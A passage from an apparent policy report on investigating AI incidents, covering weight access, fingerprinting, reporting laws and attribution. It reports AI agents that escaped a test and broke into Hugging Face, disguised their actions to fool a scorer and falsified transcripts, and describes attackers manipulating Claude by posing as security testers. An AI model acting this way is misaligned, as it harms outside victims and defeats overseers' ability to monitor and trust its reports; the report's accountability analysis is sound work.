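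| Sealed copy in escrow | Nothing until the key holders open it, then the same tests without the developer's help | Someone could steal the copy and enough of the key |
| Full transfer | Any test they like, for as long as they like | Someone could steal a working model |

A query interface is the easiest form of access to arrange but the weakest for establishing a model's identity. Investigators could compare a large sample of its replies with replies from a known model, but they would need the known model first. Song notes that such comparisons also fail if the company substitutes another model for 20% or less of the requests.

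On the developer's premises, investigators can use the exact weights, software and chips from the incident, but they need to make sure the machine isn't hashing one set of weights and running another. They could bring a clean computer, copy the weights to it under supervision, hash them there, and do the scoring on the same computer without connecting it to any network. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, outlines a related arrangement. Devices on the network record evidence and commit to it in advance, and checkers later rerun a random sample in isolated rooms. Small, simple components that both sides can inspect do the hashing and comparing, and control what information leaves the room.

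A sealed copy mainly protects against loss. The developer encrypts the weights and gives them to a custodian, and the key is split among the developer, a court and the investigating body, as with the old logs described earlier. This preserves the model even if the developer deletes its own copy, without letting the custodian use it.

Once the key holders open the copy, they need a safe place to run it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools for protecting both weights and users' data on the company's own servers. Hardware attestation could show all the key holders that only approved software handles the weights. However, noze's company blog article *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the manufacturer's security claims for the H100 GPU don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. The custodian's building would therefore still need guards.

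### Keeping the model that acted

After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. This was a reasonable way to contain a system that had just helped break into another company, but it also meant that METR could not query the model responsible for most of the attack.

The model could have scored the transcripts while contained. A model scoring a finished transcript produces only a list of probabilities, with no tools, internet connection or choice of next action. Two OpenAI employees could have decrypted the weights on an isolated machine and run a scoring program that METR had written. OpenAI finally allowed METR 400 million tokens a minute for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, reading all 1,300 transcripts once would take about ten minutes if they averaged three million tokens each. The research model would have needed much longer on one isolated machine, but a sample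 of a few thousand output tokens per transcript would probably have been enough.

Investigators can use preserved encrypted weights only if they also have the key, a hash from before the incident, and the software and settings that ran the model. Ideally, they would have some of the same type of chip. They would also want the checkpoints saved just before and after the preserved one, because match scores only show which of the available candidates fits best. Related checkpoints might match just as well, and investigators could not tell without testing them.

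Storing a 2 TB checkpoint costs about $40 a month at the cloud storage price assumed earlier, 2 cents per gigabyte a month, which is almost nothing for a developer. It would make sense for developers to keep every checkpoint involved in a serious incident until the investigators release it, as an airline must keep a plane's wreckage.

### Should investigators hold the weights?

The best objection to transferring frontier weights outright to an investigating body is that the body would become a target for spies and criminals. If it investigated several developers, it could eventually hold more valuable models than any one of them. Nobody can recall a stolen model, and a thief could run it without safeguards. The July research model would be especially attractive because it had already proved capable of helping break into real companies. Government custody is not obviously safer, given that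 the hacking group Storm-0558 read officials' email.

Developers have built defences around their servers that a small agency would struggle to match. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems, which makes copying weights slow because they are so large. This protection is imperfect for a busy service, which can produce about a terabyte of text a day. An investigation room can have a far stricter limit, because investigators only need to take out scores and short notes. At 10 KB a day, smuggling out a 2 TB model through that channel would take more than 500,000 years, though people would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk.

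For most identity questions, investigators therefore don't need their own copy of the weights. On the developer's premises, they can check the weights against a lodged fingerprint, score the transcripts, and leave with the results. They can also use the matching hardware that makes the seed check most accurate. A second team could repeat the work, which would matter to a rival company or foreign government that didn't trust the first team.

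On-site access works less well if the developer never lodged a fingerprint. Investigators can show that a checkpoint fits the transcripts, but they have to take the developer's word that it didn't withhold a better match. Taking a copy away would not help, because the developer would still have chosen which checkpoint to show them.

A copy outside the developer's control helps in other cases, such as when the company goes bankrupt, deletes the model or refuses to let anyone back in. A sealed copy would be enough in these cases, and it could include only the checkpoints involved in serious incidents. Full transfer of the weights seems justified only if investigators need to run months of experiments and the developer can't or won't host them. Even then, putting the model in an existing secure data centre would be safer than asking a new agency to build one.

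## Legal powers to obtain logs, weights and testimony

Investigators need either the developer's permission to test a model on its premises or a law that makes permission unnecessary. As of December 2026, the European Union has such a law. The United States has subpoena powers that Congress created for other purposes, and state laws that require developers to report some incidents but give investigators no access of their own.

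Several parties hold the evidence, and different legal obstacles stand in the way of each kind.

| Evidence | Usual holder | Power an investigator needs | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference logs | Developer | Preservation order, then subpoena | Privacy of customers' communications |
| Agent audit trails | Deployer | Preservation order, then subpoena | Personal data of staff and customers |
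| Weights | Developer | Preservation order, then supervised access | Trade secrets and the risk of theft |
| Training records | Developer | Subpoena, or entry to search them on site | Trade secrets |
| Staff testimony | Engineers and managers | Subpoena to testify | Self-incrimination and legal privilege |
| Cloud records | Cloud host | Preservation order, then subpoena | Privacy of unrelated customers |
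| Victim's records | Victim | Usually consent, otherwise subpoena | Fear of lawsuits, or secrecy if the victim is a government |

### How investigators learn of an incident

None of these powers helps an investigator who doesn't know that anything has happened. California tried to fix this with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the largest developers reach. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

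- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

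The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident can be a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The July attack on Hugging Face fits that description quite well, but the harm was below those thresholds.

California officials said the attack was not reportable. It injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the deception clause could have applied. Arnold and Llerena, who analyzed that clause in July, thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to elicit what they did, but doubted that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

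METR's findings in August strengthened the case for deception. The agents had disguised their actions to fool a scorer, and some had falsified parts of their transcripts. But the transcript check they were trying to fool did not exist, and the law doesn't address whether a model can subvert monitoring that exists only in its own reasoning. The last condition is also debatable. Hundreds of agents joining an attack that nobody ordered seems to make a much worse attack more likely, though one could say the same of most advances in hacking ability.

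A developer applying this definition has to judge whether its model was being deceptive, which is something an investigation is supposed to find out. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the condition of death or bodily injury to the clauses on weights and loss of control. Without that condition, agents that broke out of a test and attacked another company would probably have met the definition.

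Even if the attack had been reportable, the state would have learned little from the report. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July contained more. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report, but the reporting section, which Counsel Stack publishes in full, gives it no power to demand logs or enter a building. The section also exempts the reports from California's public-records law, though from 2027 the public will get an annual summary without company names. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. The attorney general can seek penalties and has general subpoena powers, but the subpoena powers are for investigating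 suspected violations of the law, which an unreportable incident may not involve.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*), but the reports must contain the same four items as in California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, which could perhaps require more detail. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition as the other two laws, so the same doubts about the July attack would have arisen in all three states.

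A federal bill would cover more incidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Developers above the 10^26 threshold would have 72 hours to report incidents, including loss of control even if it harmed nobody. The July attack would almost certainly have qualified. The bill would also override the reporting rules of all three states. As introduced, it grants no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one running only inside the company, but could not make the company hand over the transcripts.

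The bill would also require the largest developers, roughly five companies, to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. Such an organisation might already have much of the access an investigator would want, but the developer would be its client. Like the bills for an investigation board, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force went further, saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm, Hoefer reports. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for this. The demand has no obvious legal force. A White House task force can't impose a duty on private companies unless a statute authorises it, and Congress has passed none on AI incidents. The government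 could write such a duty into its contracts with developers. It might also try the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that Congress has to renew periodically. The Biden administration used that law in 2023 to make developers report on large training runs. A developer that does respond has to be truthful, because knowingly lying to federal officials is a crime even in a voluntary report.

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with what the Act calls "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Their reports must include relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets firmer deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified EU authorities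 of the July attack, according to GovAI. The Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation after a report.

### Inference logs and agent audit trails

An investigator's first legal step should be to preserve the evidence. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate it. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the AI system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider doesn't need the authorities' permission to go ahead once it has informed them, and the rule covers the system without mentioning its logs.

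Article 73 also doesn't apply to most of the incidents discussed so far, because it covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission (2025) excluded the separate reports on general-purpose models from its draft guidance. Since the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027. Extending it to general-purpose models, and to their logs and checkpoints, would take only a small change to the text and would help investigators greatly.

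The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets a government agency order a communications or data-processing provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, without going to a judge. An investigator could send the order on the first day and seek access later. The order wouldn't recover records that had already been deleted, and it might not cover a developer's internal tests, because the company isn't providing a service to anyone when it runs them. The main protection for records of those tests is that deleting them to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but this doesn't cover logs that expire on schedule before anyone thinks of an investigation.

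A future safety board could have subpoena power, as the Markey bill proposes, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from companies it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices. It can also order companies to file special reports without suspecting them of wrongdoing, and it can go to court if they refuse. An FTC inquiry into AI developers could therefore obtain all the transcripts METR saw and many others.

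The FTC would probably use these powers to answer a different question, such as whether a company misled customers about its safeguards. The reason a model attacked a stranger's server would matter in such a case only if it bore on what the company did or promised. The FTC also has to keep most of what it collects confidential and often closes an inquiry without publishing findings, so it could establish the facts without anyone outside the agency learning them.

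Customers' privacy is a harder problem than the company's reluctance. The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers that serve the public from giving the government the contents of customers' communications without legal process, which in practice usually means a search warrant. A judge issues a warrant only on probable cause of a crime, so a safety board investigating an accident could not get one. Whether the act covers customers' prompts to a model is unsettled, but a cautious developer would assume it does.

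The best solution is to ask the customer. In the courier's case, the board could subpoena the furniture shop for its own transcripts, or get the shop's consent, which allows the developer to release them. A subpoena to the provider is enough to get basic account details, including a customer's name and connection times, so the board could find out whom to ask. Asking the customer works badly if the customer is the suspect, but then there may well be evidence of a crime, and the FBI could apply for a warrant. For the remaining cases, a statute could let a judge approve access to the contents for a safety investigation, limited to the runs involved in the incident.

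None of this should have delayed an investigation of the July attack, because the agents were working on OpenAI's own test and not for customers.

### Weights and training records

The EU has the most far-reaching powers over models. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to provide the documentation the Act makes it keep, along with any other information needed to check compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either because that information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

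Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an API, the ordinary interface for software customers, but not access to weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added the details. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 July, the day OpenAI named its models as the attackers. Under the regulation, access can include the weights, the machines that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can see. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can specify how fast the model must respond.

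The rules took effect on 10 August, while METR was between its second and third visits to OpenAI. They would have provided much of what METR wanted but did not get. Investigators with the same access as employees could have searched the job records, run the contained research model, and looked through its training data for earlier episodes.

It is less certain that the powers extend to a model only the company can use. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing may cover the unreleased research model, but Article 55 requires developers to address risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as its use. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale and clearly falls under the Act, so the Commission could at least have started with that model. Amending the Act to name internal models would remove the doubt.

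The European Commission can require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the investigators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable, because a developer who could watch the queries would know which suspicions to prepare for. But only the Commission would then have a record of what its investigators did to the model. If the developer later objected that they had used the wrong settings or changed the model's state, nobody could check. The investigators should therefore keep their own log and deposit its digital fingerprints with an outside party, as developers should with theirs.

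The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR's July agreement with OpenAI would therefore count against it for at least a year, though it would not automatically exclude METR. The few organisations that have investigated a frontier model's conduct gained their experience through similar agreements, so the Commission may have to choose between experienced investigators and ones with no ties to the industry.

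The law protects trade secrets during an investigation but does not treat them as a reason to refuse one, although they are the usual objection to all such access. American courts routinely order companies to produce secret documents and restrict who may read them, and a federal employee who leaks a trade secret commits a crime. In the EU, the experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain suitable security. If the European Commission thinks there is an overriding interest in disclosing something, it gives the company a week to object and can then issue a reasoned decision to disclose it. The NTSB has a similar power to publish a company's secrets if a finding depends on them. However, the EU regulation does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation, so it could establish exactly what a model did without releasing a public report.

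The United States has no equivalent of Article 92, but there are proposals for one. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security* (Ortega, 2025) suggests that developers notify a government agency of an incident within 24 hours. The agency could then query the model extensively and get documents and some access to the model's internal workings. Ortega expects the internal access mainly to speed up the queries, not to reveal why a model made a decision, since no existing tool can do that reliably. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the safety case the developer wrote before release. This trigger is much better than California's because a developer can apply it without first proving deception. But the scheme would cover only models that the public can use, and most of the July agents ran on a model that was not publicly available.

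### Staff testimony and forensic reports

Logs can show that OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June, but perhaps not what staff believed at the time or had seen before. METR could interview only willing researchers, and an investigator needs a subpoena for testimony to question an unwilling one. The EU's two articles don't provide for this, because the company's authorised representatives can answer instead, and under Article 91 so can its lawyers.

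In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. Companies have no such right, so a developer can't use it to withhold logs or weights. If an engineer refuses to testify, a federal agency can offer immunity with the Attorney General's approval. The engineer must then testify, and prosecutors can't use the testimony, or anything they learn through it, against the engineer.

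Giving a witness immunity in exchange for testimony can ruin a later prosecution of that witness. Congress gave immunity to Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, for his televised testimony in 1987. A jury convicted him two years later, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because the broadcast might have influenced other witnesses. An AI board should probably ask for immunity only when an engineer knows something that the records don't contain, and take the testimony in private.

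Some staff want to talk but have signed confidentiality agreements. SB 53 bars developers from enforcing these agreements against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk, so an engineer reporting a smaller incident could not be sure of protection. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections. A law for an investigation board could void any agreement that stops an employee from answering the board's questions.

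Legal privilege is a more common obstacle than self-incrimination. Conversations between a company and its lawyers are generally confidential, and so are many documents that experts prepare for an expected lawsuit. That may cover the work of the outside experts who assisted OpenAI's lawyers. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a forensic report on its 2019 data breach, even though the work had gone through its lawyers, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. The retailer Target had run one inquiry for business purposes and a separate one for its lawyers, and in 2015 a court let it keep most of the second confidential.

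Losing access to privileged expert analysis may not matter much for attribution. Privilege protects what an expert told the company's lawyers, but not the transcripts the expert read. A board that gets the original logs, weights and test settings can do its own analysis, and should prefer to, because the company's experts were working for the company. The difficulty is mainly time, since a company that has already found the two hundred relevant transcripts could hand them over with a million others and leave the board to search. The board should therefore be able to demand the search terms, the file lists and the method staff used to select the evidence.

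A company may also hesitate to share a privileged report voluntarily, because most American courts then let private plaintiffs demand it too. A statute could provide that giving a document to the safety board does not waive the privilege. Congressional committees can subpoena both documents and witnesses, and they maintain that lawyer-client privilege does not bind them, though they often respect it in practice. A company that defies a committee may face contempt proceedings, but these can continue in court after the committee's members have left office.

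### Cloud hosts, victims and foreign companies

After an agent escapes, a cloud host can have the only records that the agent's developer did not write. An investigator of the July attack would have needed the cloud company Modal to preserve its connection records immediately. Getting the contents of the rented container that the agents used would have required either the customer's consent or a warrant. The customer was also a victim and would have had good reason to consent. A subpoena to a large host needs to name particular addresses and times, because a court would probably reject a demand for all the host's customer traffic.

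Most victims want an investigation, so investigators can usually get their logs by asking. But a victim that was careless may withhold evidence, because its customers could sue or the FTC could bring a case, as it has against many companies that let hackers steal personal data. If investigators have to rely on goodwill, such a victim may give them logs of the attack without disclosing that the attacker got in through an unchanged password. Subpoena power is therefore worth having, even if the board rarely uses it against victims.

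If the victim or the customer is a government, some of the evidence may be classified. The usual remedy is to employ investigators with security clearances and publish a version without the secrets, but the government decides what counts as secret. After an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians aboard asked for the accident report. The government said the report would expose secret equipment, and in 1953 the Supreme Court let it withhold the report without any judge having read it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and appeared to contain little about the equipment. A board should at least be able to have a judge with clearance read what an agency wants to withhold.

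An American subpoena generally reaches logs and other documents that a company controls, even if they are on a server in Ireland. The CLOUD Act of 2018 makes this explicit for customers' communications. But the order may conflict with another country's law. EU data protection law does not recognise a foreign order to hand over personal data unless an international agreement supports it, though it has exceptions for some transfers. China forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. An American subpoena has almost no effect on a Chinese developer with no American office.

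The EU has more influence over foreign developers because they want to sell there. Article 92 of the AI Act applies to them through a representative in the EU, and the fines depend on worldwide turnover. Inspecting weights in California under EU rules seems more realistic than sending a copy to Brussels, which the US government might oppose on security grounds. The EU and the US could also share results. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5), which allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed a suitable agreement.

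A country that is harmed by an incident but does not have the developer's engineers or records within its borders is in the weakest position. In Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government portal in June, a parliamentary inquiry can summon Australian officials and a developer's local subsidiary to testify and produce documents, and Parliament can punish a refusal as contempt. But the engineers and transcripts are in the United States, and Parliament has no practical way to compel the engineers to testify or to obtain the transcripts. The maximum fine for a company is A$25,000, so bad publicity is a bigger threat to a large developer than the fine.

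### Safe harbour and the case for liability

Investigators want engineers to describe their mistakes, as do lawyers for anyone harmed by those mistakes. Hoefer notes that a candid report may lay out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Without any protection, companies have a strong reason to send short reports that their lawyers have checked line by line.

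IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore suggests "safe harbor provisions" against liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, along with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A provision that only keeps the report itself out of court would still let the victim sue over the incident using other evidence. But if the provision frees a company from liability for whatever it reports, a developer could run a careless test, damage someone else's business and avoid paying damages by reporting the incident on time.

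The case against the broader protection is strong. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no way to prevent it, yet it had to clean up after the attack. A developer that never pays for such damage has less reason to stop a test when an alert comes in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a developer's other duties, though it calls liability the hardest piece to define.

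Lawsuits also produce evidence. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, and the plaintiff can demand documents and question engineers under oath. But most cases settle, often with the evidence under seal, so liability can make companies more careful without anyone else learning what went wrong. And the courier in the sofa case would not sue over one unauthorised login.

An incident reporting system that tries to serve both learning and accountability tends to fail. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power and healthcare, and found that few systems aim at both, because the two goals often require opposite designs. For example, a company won't volunteer its errors to an agency that can fine it for them. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both goals may take separate systems, as in aviation.

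US law already has a workable compromise for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 keeps a company's report to CISA, and any document created solely to prepare it, out of court, but doesn't protect records that existed for other reasons. If the same rule had covered the July attack, Hugging Face could not have used OpenAI's report in a lawsuit, but it could still have demanded the documents most likely to show negligence: the alert of 27 June, the staff's messages about it and the agents' transcripts.

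An AI law should extend this protection to interviews with investigators, which the company's staff would otherwise have the most reason to avoid. It should also withdraw the protection from a company that reports late without good cause, leaves out something important or lets the logs expire. Some plaintiffs would lose useful evidence, because engineers may admit things in interviews that they never wrote down. That loss seems acceptable, since without the protection they would probably not have told the investigators either.

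In the EU, the Commission both evaluates models and fines the companies that make them, and a company's answers can contribute to the case for a fine. Its investigators can demand far more records than any American safety body can, but company lawyers will probably have reviewed the explanations that come with them.

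## When records are missing or the finding is disputed

Subpoenas and inspections work only on companies that a court or regulator can punish. In some incidents there will be no such company, or no records left to demand. Victims of hacking have long faced this problem because spies and criminals don't hand over their logs, but investigators have still identified many of the attackers.

### Naming an attacker who won't cooperate

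In 1998 American investigators discovered that intruders were taking files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how the investigators started from traces on the victims' computers and added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead photographs, which they searched for new communications equipment on suspect buildings. They attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

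The security company CrowdStrike did something similar in 2014 with much more ordinary sources. One of its researchers traced the nickname "cpyy", which had appeared in several breaches, to a man whose online photo album had a folder called "office". Details in the pictures led CrowdStrike to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

Some clues are much easier to fake than others. Rid and Buchanan point out that a careful attacker can fake their working hours and the language settings of the machine that produced the code, two clues that investigators often rely on. Mistakes are usually better evidence. For example, the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, used the same username to advertise the site and to ask for technical help, and the request included an email address with his real name.

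Piling up clues that are easy to fake doesn't help as much as it seems to. Suppose three clues point to one country, and each appears in 90% of attacks by that country and 10% of other attacks. If the clues were independent, all three together would be 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times as likely if the country were guilty as if it weren't. But if 5% of other attackers would frame the country by faking all three, the ratio drops to about 14, and no number of further clues of this kind could raise it above 20. These figures are invented, and Rid and Buchanan warn that formulas can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Still, the possibility of forgery does limit how high the ratio can go, and only evidence that a forger couldn't plant, such as an intercepted order, can raise it past that limit.

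AI is also making sophistication, a traditional clue to who is behind an attack, less useful. Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took so much work that only a few governments could have built it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), sophistication is no longer a reliable clue, because individuals using AI now run campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

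Certainty usually falls as an inquiry moves from how an attack worked to who ordered it and why. Rid and Buchanan therefore recommend wording that shows how certain each finding is, as did Sherman Kent, a pioneer of intelligence analysis. American intelligence analysts now use a fixed scale on which "likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. They separately rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, depending on how good the evidence is. An investigator might think it very likely that one model ran most of the July agents, but with only moderate confidence, because the estimate depends on OpenAI's labels.

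An investigator of an AI incident should grade the evidence on each of the five attribution questions separately. If a report gives one overall grade, readers may mistake strong evidence about the software for strong evidence about the motive.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the courier again finds an intruder in its staff portal, but this time no developer comes forward. The table gives a rough idea of what investigators could still establish.

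| | Open-weight model on private machines | Stolen weights | Developer in a state that refuses to cooperate | Human posing as a rogue AI, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What software acted? | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Which model? | Perhaps the family | Yes, with enough text and the developer's help | Perhaps, if outsiders can use the model | Only with a developer's or operator's logs |
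| Who launched it, with what instructions? | The person sometimes, the instructions only from a seized machine | The person sometimes, the instructions only from a seized machine | Sometimes the organisation, rarely the instructions | The person sometimes, from accounts and payments |
| Why did it act? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Partly, if the original developer helps | Possibly, from the developer's records | No | Depends on who made the model |

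When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no company has an inference log to subpoena. Investigators can download the likely models without anyone's permission and score how likely each is to have produced any text they recover, though a victim's log alone will seldom be enough. The operator may also have trained the model further in private, in which case investigators can't download the exact version. Their best hope is to trace the operator through rented servers, payments or a reused nickname. If the police then seize a machine with its transcripts intact, the case may be easier than one in which a company chooses what to hand over.

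After a model's weights are stolen, the developer still has a copy and can test whether they produced a recovered text. A match shows that the weights were run, but not whether the developer or the thief ran them. A developer also has a reason to claim a theft falsely, to shift the blame, so investigators should ask for evidence of the theft itself, such as network records whose digital fingerprints a witness received before the incident.

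A thief needs somewhere to run the model, and that can leave evidence. A 2 TB model, the size assumed earlier, fills the memory of 25 H100 chips, which have 80 GB each. Few customers rent that many without someone noticing. But if the thief compresses the weights from 16 bits per number to 4, they take up 500 GB and fit on a single eight-chip server, which is fairly ordinary to rent. If the model copied itself out, there may be no human operator to find, but the server still has to be charged to someone's account, perhaps a stolen one.

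A state that refuses to cooperate creates the most dangerous uncertainty. If the July agents had escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory and Beijing had rejected every request for information, investigators might still have traced them to the laboratory through Hugging Face's log, the cloud host's records and some intercepted messages. That evidence would probably not have shown whether the attack was a failed test or deliberate espionage, and a government that guessed wrong could have retaliated for an accident. The risk of retaliation would have given Beijing a good reason to cooperate, since only its own records could have proved that nobody ordered the attack. Other countries might have dismissed those records as forgeries unless the laboratory had already deposited cryptographic fingerprints of them with a witness abroad.

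A human attacker may also want to blame a rogue AI, and that excuse has become plausible since July. Investigators can often tell that software did the work, because nobody types several commands a second. But the speed doesn't show that the software acted without orders, since a person can fake a rogue agent just by launching an AI agent and deleting the instructions they gave it.

A chain of thought found on an abandoned server that includes the line "I decided to do this myself" deserves suspicion, because hackers have lied about who they are before. After the 2016 theft of emails from the US Democratic Party's national committee, a persona called Guccifer 2.0 claimed responsibility. Investigators concluded that the persona was probably a cover for Russian state hackers, partly because of traces in a document it released (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017, *Stateless Attribution*).

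An agent could pose as a person by slowing down, keeping office hours and making typing errors. Investigators could expose it with the developer's inference log, but they would first need to know which developer to ask. Until then, they would have to look for evidence that is harder for an agent to fake, such as a phone contract or bank account in a real person's name.

### Anthropic's finding about a Chinese state group

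Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed attacks on about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. A handful of the attacks succeeded. The group used Claude, Anthropic's model, for an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. They got Claude to take part by saying they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences.

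Anthropic had good evidence for much of this, because the attackers' accounts, prompts and outputs were on its own systems. It had less direct evidence about who the account holders worked for, and its report gives none for the link to China. It publicly claimed "high confidence" in that link, as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons for linking the hackers to the Chinese state. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The group also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had other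 evidence that he couldn't disclose.

The working hours are weak evidence, since an impostor could copy them. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but readers could not check it. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as addresses and file fingerprints) that let other defenders look for the same intruder. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for this, and Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing indicators privately with companies and research labs. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical details and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

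Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a large American company's model, where they were likely to get caught. She thought they might have wanted attention, to show Washington what they could do. The choice would also fit an attempt to frame China, although Saade didn't suggest that.

By December 2026, no government or other company seems to have published independent evidence for the link. Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a catalogue of hacking groups and malware, repeats the link as fact and adds that the campaign lasted 18 months, a figure not in Anthropic's report. Readers who don't trace the claim to its source can mistake such repetition for corroboration. Anthropic used weaker wording in September 2026, calling the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

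Another case in the September report shows how outside sources could corroborate an attribution. Anthropic found an apparently Russian group using Claude against Ukrainian and European targets. Anthropic's attribution agreed with public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. In July, Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi.

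The finding about China may well be right, but outsiders who believe it have to rely on Anthropic's reputation. An independent body could have read the evidence that Klein couldn't disclose, looked for signs of an impostor, and published its own grade without revealing sources.

### Who would believe a national body?

A national investigator is easiest to believe when its finding goes against its own country. If an American board blamed an American developer for an attack on a French hospital, France would have little reason to doubt it. If the board decided that the hospital's software had caused the agent to misbehave, French officials would want to see the transcripts. If it blamed a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government would probably reject the finding whatever the evidence, and some neutral countries would wait for more evidence.

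Governments often make this worse by withholding their reasons. In October 2016 American officials publicly blamed Russia for the theft of the Democrats' emails but gave no evidence, and technical experts widely criticised the report that followed, as Davis and colleagues note. The officials were legitimately protecting their sources, but sceptics couldn't tell whether those sources existed.

Even detailed evidence may not persuade the accused. In 2013 the security company Mandiant traced a long series of thefts to a Chinese military unit and released more than 3,000 technical indicators. China's foreign ministry called the claim "groundless criticism". Still, everyone else could use the indicators to test the claim, and a report can hope to convince the countries that haven't made up their minds. Those countries also know from cases like EgyptAir 990 that national investigators can disagree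 in good faith.

### A consortium without states and a team created by states

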